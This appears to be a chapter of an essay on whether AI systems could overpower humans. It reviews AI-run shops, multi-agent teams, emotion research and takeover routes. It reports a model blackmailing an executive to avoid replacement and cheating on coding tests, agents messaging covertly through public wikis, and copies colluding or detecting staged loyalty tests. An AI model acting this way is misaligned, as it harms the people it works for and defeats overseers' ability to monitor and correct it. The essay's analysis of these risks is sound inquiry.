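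An agent named Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm since April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) adds that Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It also reports that the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

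In its first weeks, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Much of that was for setup, but the café was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the AI often costs at least as much as the café earns that day.

These failures could be due to older models, so a test that Andon Labs ran with current ones is more informative. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that three leading models each started five online businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. They had bank accounts, email and web hosting, and they could create further agents to assist them. They were not allowed to contact strangers to find customers. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*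 add up as follows:

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. A model that did nothing at all would have beaten all three.

It would be unfair to conclude much from 77 hours, since very few human businesses make a profit in their first three days, and Andon Labs did not give 15 people the same money and rules for comparison. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson, whose company sells a platform for AI-run businesses, has argued that people could not run the office vending machine much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He may be right about the vending machine, but the café and the store have each had months, and neither has shown an advantage over human shopkeepers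 like the one Leela has over human chess players.

### Why some contests favour machines

AI systems have an enormous advantage in games with fixed rules, a smaller and less certain one in short conversations, and so far none in running a shop. Practice explains much of this difference, as well as much of AI's lead on tasks a computer can check. A chess program can start a new game at once, but a café can't repeat its first summer. If that summer goes badly, the manager can't tell whether the menu, the prices or the rain was to blame.

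The rules of a contest also affect whether better thinking wins. In chess, nobody may add pieces halfway through the game, and a player who walks away loses. But a shop's customers are free to leave, and that is their easiest way to win. Mona's customers didn't have to outthink it, because they could buy their coffee somewhere else.

Persuasion is more like chess when the aim is a change of opinion that researchers can measure straight away. Every conversation in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues produced a score within minutes, which is why they could train models to be more persuasive. Companies could do the same with millions of conversations, so AI will probably get better at changing opinions of this kind. But no one can collect tens of thousands of attempts to turn an officer against his government, so AI can't be trained for that in the same way.

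Some of the failures in shops may soon disappear. Andon Labs thinks Mona kept ordering too much because earlier orders had dropped out of the text it could take into account, and engineers can build agents with better memories. But a better memory would not bring in customers or make the clerk in San Francisco follow Luna's instructions.

Of the six superpowers on Bostrom's list, hacking is probably the most like chess. An attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, and can practise on a copy of the software without alerting anyone. An AI system could therefore become much better than people at breaking into computers while still mediocre at managing a café. To turn stolen money or data into power, it would have to get people to work for it or find a way to do without them.

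## Whether AI systems can act and decide as groups

One way for an AI system to do without people is to work with other AI systems. In a 2015 Edge essay, Provine predicted that humans would prevail and listed teamwork among their advantages. At the time, no one had built a team of machines worth fearing. Companies now run teams of thousands of agents, and these teams have solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But a large team can still work poorly as a group if its members all make the same mistakes or stop cooperating when nobody is directing them.

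### How a team of agents works

To make a team of AI agents, engineers start many copies of a language model, give each its own instructions and decide what it can read and write. Often a coordinating agent divides a task into parts, hands them to worker agents and combines the results. The workers may send each other messages or leave notes in shared files, which act as the team's memory because each agent can process only a limited amount of text at once. If the agents disagree, they can vote, criticise each other's answers for a few rounds (researchers call this debate) or leave the decision to the coordinator.

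Anthropic described a team of this kind in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). One copy of Claude Opus 4 coordinated several copies of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, which searched the web at the same time. On Anthropic's own test of research questions, the team did 90% better than Opus 4 alone. But such teams produced and read about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of web searching, the amount of text alone accounted for about 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from doing more work rather than from coordinating.

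### Why copies are not automatically a group

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group decides better than its members. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and two of the judges might as well stay at home. Most real groups are somewhere in between. The third column of the table supposes that the judges are right or wrong together half the time and judge independently the other half:

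| Number of judges | Always independent | Alike half the time | Always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% | 70% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 81.1% | 70% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 85.0% | 70% |

As a jury of independent judges grows, it soon becomes almost infallible. But if the judges think alike half the time, a jury of any size is right at most 85% of the time. Voting can also make a group less accurate than its members. If three independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time.

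Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to have the same misconceptions. They don't always give the same answer, because language models choose their words partly at random. Voting can cancel out the random errors. In *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li and colleagues (2024) took the most common of 15 answers from a small version of Meta's Llama 2. On school mathematics, this did about as well as a single answer from a version five times larger.

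Mixing models from different companies has limited benefit because the models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

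Du and colleagues (2023) had three copies of a chatbot answer school mathematics problems, read each other's answers and try again. A single copy got 77% right, compared with 81% for a majority vote and 85% after debate. But *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that voting accounts for nearly all of the gain on most tests. In the paper's mathematical model, discussion alone does not bring agents closer to the right answer on average, because a confident mistake can spread as easily as a correction.

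A team of AI agents does much better if something outside the team can check whether an answer is right. Then 9,999 out of 10,000 agents can be wrong, as long as one is right and can show it. This is why the most impressive achievements by teams of agents are in mathematics and in searching large databases.

### Two large teams

The largest team worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations for the flow of a liquid or gas can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company started groups of agents on several famous problems in early September. Agents could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once. About 88 hours after the first agents started, the group had a proof that a fluid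 at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to put the proof into a form a computer could check.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they evidently did most of their work alone. They could hardly have worked any other way, because a group of 10,000 contains about 50 million pairs, and one conversation per pair would have taken far more messages than they sent. Human organisations have departments and managers for the same reason.

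In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. However, OpenAI used an unreleased model whose running costs are unknown.

Later in September, Anthropic announced that a team of Claude agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Their only instruction was to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, writes that one agent planned and carried out each task while a second reviewed it, and that agents added new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949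 sessions, they scored 3,564 candidates and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

One agent made the discovery while following a tangent. It was reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature before filing its report. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

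In the DNA team's search, one member found something and the others mainly made it more likely that somebody would. The mathematicians' agents, by contrast, had to build on each other's partial results, which is closer to what people usually mean by teamwork.

### How much people contributed

OpenAI's staff did much of the organising. They chose the problems and told some groups to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove that they don't. When about 100 agents solved an easier problem on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution to start from. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. The winning group received ideas this way.

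The groups explored separately before they shared ideas, much as Henrich and Muthukrishna recommend for human inventors. Inventors can settle too early on one approach if they all hear about it at once. But people decided when to separate and connect the groups, so the success doesn't show that 10,000 agents would organise themselves this well.

OpenAI also had a hint, because it started the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list that includes Navier–Stokes. The rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Willison, the two had worked on related problems for almost a year, with much help from Claude and Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their Codex sessions and says he got no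 answer.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. The company said anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem in a quite different way, according to the company, but that their Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's.

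The dispute over the enzymes is similar. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had studied them with colleagues for four years and kept unpublished drafts on a private Claude account. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and knew of no earlier publication about the system.

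Anthropic said in its announcement that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes a more precise account from the technical report. The search ran without human intervention, but the scientists directed the analysis that followed, for which Claude wrote and ran the code. People did all the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas told CNN that such systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

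If either team got its main idea from people's unpublished work, it was less original than it appeared. That would weaken the case that AI teams can make discoveries by themselves, but hardly affect the case that they can divide up work and combine the results. Thousands of agents still turned an idea into a complete proof in less than four days.

### When more agents help

Two successes don't show how often teams do better than a single agent, since companies rarely announce the projects in which 10,000 agents found nothing. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, is a fairer test. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and gave each the same computing budget. The results depended heavily on the task:

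| Task | Effect of using a team |
|---|---|
| Analysing a company's finances | 81% better with a coordinator |
| Finding information on the web | 9% better when agents talked directly to each other |
| Planning a long series of steps in a game | 39% to 70% worse with every kind of team |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can study sales while another studies costs. In the planning game, each step depends on the one before, so the agents used much of their budget explaining to each other what they had done. Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. If one agent working alone succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding others usually helped little or made results worse.

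How a team shared information also affected its mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, but only about fourfold when a coordinator checked them. These models date from 2025, and better ones may waste less effort on coordination, but Amdahl's law will still limit what teams can add to planning.

In a plot against a government, AI agents could easily divide up the search for weaknesses in thousands of computer networks, but they would find it much harder to divide up the decision about when to act.

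### Agreement without a leader

In the studies described so far, people or a coordinating agent set up the cooperation. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether agents could reach agreement without either. They repeatedly paired agents at random within populations of 24 to 200, and both agents in a pair chose a name from the same list. The two earned points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own last few rounds and was not told that it belonged to a population.

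The populations nevertheless settled on a single name, much as a country might settle on driving on the left without a law. They also favoured some names over others, even when agents tested alone showed no preference. This group preference appeared only after agents had played several rounds and had different memories. Testing one agent at a time would therefore not reveal how a population will behave.

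A small group of agents that always used a different name from the rest could sometimes change the whole population's choice. The share of agents needed ranged from a few per cent to well over half, depending on the model. Someone who controlled a few agents might therefore be able to steer many others.

Sharing something scarce is harder than agreeing on a name, because everyone gains from agreeing on a name. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of sharing in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time. If each takes 12, the stock drops to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty the lake in the third.

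Most of the models emptied the lake, and even the best kept fisheries and similar resources going for a full year in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents competed even though they were copies of the same model. They did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may cooperate better, but the experiment shows that copies of the same model can have conflicting interests if each has its own catch to look after.

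Agents that work together for a long time can also drift from their task. In Anthropic's office shop, an AI agent acting as chief executive was supposed to keep the shopkeeper agent from giving too much away, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. A human manager might have been stricter. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

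Larger communities of agents can look more social than they are. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million members. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind them. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that Moltbook's agents hardly changed in response to each other and that none had lasting influence. The agents posted and replied constantly but formed nothing like the traditions or politics that Provine had wondered about.

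More worryingly, agents seem able to communicate when nobody wants them to. In early September 2026, Willison reported that OpenAI's "rogue agents" had been caught communicating through public wikis, which anyone can edit. So even a company that controls its agents' official messages may miss other messages between them.

### Intelligence as a society

The sociologist James Evans, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton and the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas think that groups are the natural form for advanced AI. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they argue that intelligence has always been social. They expect its next great increase to resemble the growth of a city, with many specialised people and machines, more than the growth of one enormous mind.

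Agüera y Arcas gives the historical side of this argument in his chapter for Antikythera. He compares AI to earlier steps in evolution in which separate living things joined into a larger whole, divided up the work and found new ways to pass on information. Single cells became animals this way, and solitary insects became colonies. City dwellers have also become parts of a whole that none of them understands. In one study he cites, most people, including many frequent cyclists, could not correctly draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go.

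Evans and his coauthors also see a kind of society inside single models. When a model such as DeepSeek-R1 works through a hard problem, it often writes something like an argument between people who question and correct each other. In related experiments, strengthening a feature in the model linked to conversational surprise roughly doubled the model's success at a number puzzle. This suggests that the simulated argument helps the model solve problems. It is still a weak substitute for a jury, because all the voices come from one model and draw on the same knowledge.

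If Evans and his coauthors are right, Provine was wrong to think that sociality separates people from machines. Their picture also differs from MIRI's, in which people face a superintelligence with a single set of aims. A society of AI systems might contain rivals, and some might side with people. The three propose using these divisions by giving AI systems institutions with checks and balances, in which some systems monitor others. The idea depends on the monitors having different weaknesses from the systems they watch. Models tend to make the same mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that the monitors would.

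### What each kind of group lacks

AI systems can now work as teams, dividing labour, sharing results, checking one another and reaching agreement, sometimes faster than any human group could. But in the successful cases, people chose the goal, paid for the computers and decided what counted as success. Groups of agents have so far been much less reliable when left to run themselves without that support.

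Human groups last partly because their members have led different lives and have to live with the results of what they do. A nurse, an accountant and a farmer are likely to notice different problems with a plan. Someone who cheats a colleague may lose her job and her reputation, whereas an AI agent usually has no lasting identity to protect, and its operator can delete it however it behaves. Engineers can imitate some of these conditions by giving agents different information, records of past behaviour and rewards for good work, but these measures help only if they affect what the agents do.

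Legitimacy is harder for AI agents to imitate. People who lose an election usually accept the result because they think the voters had a right to decide. A vote among agents can help to choose an answer, but it gives no one outside the team a reason to obey. If one agent could make 10,000 copies of itself before the count, the other agents would have little reason to accept the result either.

Besides exact copying, groups of AI agents have the advantage of fast, easy communication. An agent can send a long report to thousands of others in seconds, though each still needs time and computing power to read it.

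Exact copying has a strange effect on loyalty. The similarity that makes copies a poor jury could make them good conspirators. Suppose a plot has 1,000 human members, and each independently has a 1% chance of informing the police. The chance that nobody informs is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.004%

If the members are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 99%. Real copies sometimes decide differently, so a large plot among them could still leak. Their similarity also lets a company test them by putting a single copy into a staged plot thousands of times and counting how often it informs. The result would mean little if the model could detect that the plot was staged.

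## Whether a lack of feeling makes machines weaker, safer or more dangerous

Sceptics draw three conclusions from the idea that machines lack feelings, and each needs its own evidence. Some argue that a machine without feelings will make bad decisions, because emotion guides human judgement. Others argue that it will handle people badly, because it can't know what they are going through. Either failing would make it a weaker opponent. Still others think it would have no motive to harm anyone, which would make it safer however capable it was. A lack of feeling could also make machines more dangerous if they conspired. People who betray a conspiracy are often frightened, ashamed or sorry for its intended victims. If copies of an AI model felt nothing, they would not have these reasons to go to the police, although their training might lead them to do so.

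A lack of feeling could also make a capable machine more dangerous. Empathy, guilt and fear stop many people from doing harm, so a machine without them might do things that nearly everyone would refuse to do.

### Emotion as a guide to decisions

The best-known argument that good decisions need emotion is the neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). It holds that people learn to associate options with feelings about how they turned out in the past. When a bad option comes up again, the body reacts, or the brain imitates such a reaction, which helps steer the person away. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) compares a negative marker to "an alarm bell".

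Damasio wanted to explain the behaviour of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were impaired and they made poor decisions in daily life. To study this in the laboratory, his group invented the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw 100 cards from four decks and try to win as much play money as they can. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty:

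| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | $100 | $50 |
| Total wins over ten cards | $1,000 | $500 |
| Total penalties over ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result over ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Nobody told the players any of this. Healthy players gradually came to prefer the $50 decks. They also began to sweat slightly before drawing from a $100 deck, which the researchers detected by measuring how well the skin conducted electricity. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Damasio's group reported that both changes began before the players knew which decks were bad. The patients never began to sweat before drawing from a bad deck, and they kept choosing the bad decks even after some had realised which ones were bad.

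Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The original researchers had asked only broad questions, such as what players knew and felt about the game. Maia and McClelland had 20 students rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses, first after 20 cards and then after every ten. Nearly every student who was choosing well could also say which decks were best and support the choice with figures. The students' answers showed knowledge of the best decks more reliably than their play did.

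Maia and McClelland also offered another explanation for the sweating. The bad decks in the original game had the largest swings between winning and losing. When other researchers gave the good decks the largest swings instead, players sweated more before drawing from those decks. Sweating may therefore show that a person expects a big gamble, whether or not it is a bad one.

The patients may have had trouble giving up a habit. One of the $100 decks starts with nine wins in a row before a $1,250 penalty on the tenth card. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reshuffled the decks so that the bad ones no longer looked good at the start, patients with the same kind of brain damage did about as well as healthy people.

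Bechara and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that markers replace reasoning or must be unconscious. They argued that giving up a habit requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is emotional. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, since almost anything that stopped a person could count as an emotion. But they were right that conscious knowledge alone did not stop the patients from choosing bad decks, and Maia and McClelland admitted that they could not fully explain why people who know a deck is bad keep choosing it.

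### How a program can learn the same lesson

Even if Damasio is right about people, machines may not need emotions. The patients had lost part of a brain that evolved to use emotional signals, so their failures are weak evidence about a system that engineers built to work without them.

Programs that learn by reinforcement already have something that does part of the same work. They receive a number, called a reward, after each action, and use it to update an estimate of how good the action is. A common rule is

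new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest result counts. Suppose a program with α = 0.1 starts with an estimate of zero and draws from the $100 deck with the late penalty. After nine wins, its estimate is about +$61 a card. The tenth card wins $100 and loses $1,250, which brings the estimate down to about −$60. The program now has a reason to avoid the deck, much as a player with a bad feeling about it would, although hardly anyone would say that a rule this simple feels anything.

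The patients resemble a program with α set too high. Bechara and colleagues cite an analysis that found the patients' choices followed the most recent outcome instead of all past ones. The patients left a bad deck after a loss, but they came back sooner and more often than healthy players. If α were 1, a single $100 win would erase the $1,250 penalty from the program's estimate. With α = 0.1, the same win would raise the estimate only from −$60 to −$44.

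In his essay for Edge, Provine credited irrational acts with "nudging us out of unproductive ruts and into creative solutions". Programs can get out of ruts too. A program that always chose the deck of cards with the highest estimated payoff might settle on the first one that paid and never try the others, so engineers often make programs choose at random some of the time.

Maia and McClelland note that many models of unconscious learning in people rely on changes to the connections in a neural network, not on signals from the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects Damasio's claim that emotion guides decisions through bodily signals as a revival of a weak nineteenth-century theory.

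Emotion can also make decisions worse. A poker player who has just lost a big hand may bet recklessly to win the money back, an urge the poker program Libratus did not have. Bechara and colleagues themselves report that patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people on some tasks.

Feeling may still help people when there is no set measure of success. A program that learns from rewards needs someone to define them, whereas a person's feelings give her a rough judgement of almost anything, from the smell of milk to a job offer. This could be one reason AI is weaker at open-ended judgement than at checkable problems, but a shortage of examples to learn from would also explain it. The evidence doesn't support the general claim that a machine must feel to decide well.

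### Understanding what other people feel

A machine could be good at cards and hopeless with people. To find out whether language models understand emotions, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six of them five tests that psychologists had designed for people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test taker has to say whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Each model took each test ten times:

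| What the test measures | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising which emotion a situation causes | 78% | 60% |
| Recognising mixtures of emotions | 85% | 67% |
| Choosing what would most help someone in distress | 78% | 52% |
| Managing one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. The human scores came from earlier studies, mostly of students, so the models were compared with ordinary test takers, not therapists or diplomats. Some of the questions are freely available online and may have been in the models' training data. But the models' lead was largest on the two workplace tests, and the questions about managing one's own emotions are under copyright, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

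Schlegel and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write new versions of the tests, which 467 people took along with the originals. The new questions were about as difficult overall as the originals, and other volunteers judged that 88% of the new situations were not close copies of any original. Writing a good question requires knowing why the wrong answers are wrong, so the results are further evidence that the model had learned something general about emotions.

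The tests have limits. They describe each situation clearly and offer a short list of answers, whereas in real life an upset colleague may say that everything is fine. They come from Australia and Switzerland, and a good response there may be a poor one elsewhere. They also measure knowledge about feelings, not the ability to share them, so a confidence trickster might do very well on them.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes earlier research in which medical professionals compared answers to patients' questions without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to the doctor's in 78.6% of 585 cases, and found the AI's answers more empathetic. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, evaluators also rated AI replies above those of trained crisis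 responders.

Knowing the source changes how people feel about a reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. When the labels were accurate, the two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard whether the reply came from an AI or a human.

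In Wenger and colleagues' first experiment, 152 volunteers imagined painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a reply from one of two decks, accurately labelled "human" and "AI". They chose the human deck more often, but rated the AI replies higher when they chose them. The pattern held in three further studies, one of which used painful experiences from the participants' own lives. People who choose an AI reply may be more inclined to like it, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the choices.

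This preference could be a real obstacle for an AI system that needed people's loyalty. A friend's sympathy is also a sign that the friend will help later, which a well-written paragraph alone is not. The obstacle is smaller for a system that only needs to change minds. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found no significant loss of persuasive power when readers knew that an AI had written a political message. A system could also hide that it was an AI. In short written exchanges, then, a machine can handle people well whether or not it feels anything, though nobody has shown that it could keep their trust for years.

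### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Researchers can also look for emotions inside a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, such as fear or calm, without naming the emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the numbers over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left a pattern typical of that emotion.

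The patterns respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. When a user wrote that he felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more, the "terrified" pattern was stronger if he had taken a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than if he had taken 1,000, though the rest of the message was identical. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) also found emotion patterns in language models and showed that they were consistent across languages.

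To find out whether the patterns affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues added or subtracted them while the model was running, a technique called steering:

new activity = old activity + *k* × *L* × (emotion pattern)

Here *L* is the usual size of the activity at that point in the model, the pattern has a length of one, and *k* sets the strength. They tried this in a version of the fictional workplace in which models had blackmailed people. The model reads that it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. A change of only 5% of the usual activity had a large effect:

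| Change to the model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |

Desperation also made the model cheat more on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. Across seven such tasks, it cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it. In one example, the model's written reasoning stayed composed while it cheated, so a reader would have noticed nothing unusual.

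Pleasant emotions could also do harm. Strengthening the "loving" pattern made the model flatter people and support their delusions, while weakening it made the model harsh. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but extreme anger reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the executive's affair and had nothing left to threaten him with.

These results are strong evidence that emotion concepts affect what a model does, but weaker evidence of how often models behave badly in ordinary use, because the blackmail results come from an earlier version of the model. Sofroniew and colleagues used that version because the finished one too often recognised the scenario as a test.

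### Functional and felt emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion. A felt emotion is an experience, such as the dread of waiting for a medical result. A thermostat is a crude example of behaviour without experience, since it responds to cold but, as far as anyone knows, doesn't feel it.

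Claude's functional emotions differ from human ones. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood, only patterns that track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The model uses the same patterns to represent emotion in its own replies, in the user and in characters in stories. It has no racing heart or stress hormones. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model trained on human writing would learn how fear relates to anger or shame even if it had no emotions of its own. Steering, which means altering these patterns directly, could still change its output, because the model uses emotion concepts to predict text. On this view, states that depend on the system's own history and circumstances, and that human writing can't fully explain, would be better evidence of emotion in the system itself.

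A novelist can write a terrified character without being terrified, but a language model also acts through the character it writes. If the character sends a threatening email, a real email goes out. Anyone who wants to predict the model's behaviour therefore has to take its functional emotions seriously, whether or not it feels them. None of these experiments can show whether it does, and Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether the model is conscious.

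In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor writes that an AI tool is "dark inside", without consciousness or the capacity for pain, joy, fear or love. At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns about losing control of AI, how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become "superhuman" merely by solving problems faster. She thinks the word "superhuman" hides what people most value about being human.

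Vallor's objection is a good one against anyone who treats problem-solving as the whole of a mind. It could also discourage people from handing moral decisions to a machine just because it is better at mathematics. But lacking the qualities she values doesn't make a machine less dangerous, since it could still break into a power station. Vallor doesn't claim otherwise, and she agrees with Bengio that it is dangerous to put powerful, unpredictable systems in charge of infrastructure and weapons.

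### Motives and restraints

Some harm depends on feeling. A machine that feels no jealousy won't attack a romantic rival, one that feels no humiliation won't take revenge for an insult, and, if Pinker is right, one that did not evolve has no urge to dominate. But instrumental convergence could still lead it to harm people who were in its way. The steering experiments point to another route to harm, since a model can learn from human writing something that works like desperation. Neither route requires the machine to feel anything, so a lack of feeling is not enough to make it safe.

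People who fear that a lack of feeling would make machines more dangerous often compare such a machine to a psychopath, who has little empathy, guilt or fear but may still be intelligent and charming. Research on brain damage gives the comparison some support. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues studied two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities but severely impaired social behaviour. Two patients can't establish a general rule, but they show that normal intelligence doesn't guarantee decent conduct.

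One of the steering results supports the same conclusion. When Sofroniew and colleagues reduced the "nervous" pattern, the model blackmailed more often and expressed fewer moral doubts. In one run it called the use of leverage for good ends "strategic excellence". Some nervousness seems to have restrained the model, as it does many people.

The comparison with psychopaths is misleading in other respects. Psychopaths want money, status and excitement, and many get caught because they act on impulse. A machine without feelings would have none of these desires unless training supplied something similar. Habit and principle can also keep people honest without empathy. An accountant may refuse to falsify the books for a client she dislikes, and engineers can try to train a machine to refuse in the same way. Inducing calm in the steering experiment eliminated the blackmail, so a machine doesn't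 have to be agitated to behave well.

Fear helps the authorities because it makes threats of punishment work. A machine can be deterred without feeling fear if it treats being switched off as a loss and as a likely punishment. But a copy that expects other copies to finish its work may not treat being switched off as a loss.

The absence of restraining feelings such as pity would matter even if machines never had harmful aims of their own. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will feel pity and refuse. Armed machines would refuse only if someone had trained them to, and the ruler might control the training.

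The evidence supports the worry that an unfeeling machine would lack restraints more than the hope that it would be weak or harmless. It does not show that machines must feel to be safe, but they do need something that, like a conscience, reliably restrains them under pressure. Engineers can't yet confirm that a model has this by reading its calm, well-written explanations.

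## Whether an AI system could prevail against organised human opposition

A machine without any restraint could still lose, because it would face governments, companies and billions of people, many of them with AI systems of their own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", which holds that people will have many chances to step in before a system becomes too powerful to stop.

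The number of chances people get to stop an AI system depends on how it gains power. It might seize power suddenly or build up wealth and influence slowly, or people might hand power over because they find delegating useful.

### Sudden seizure

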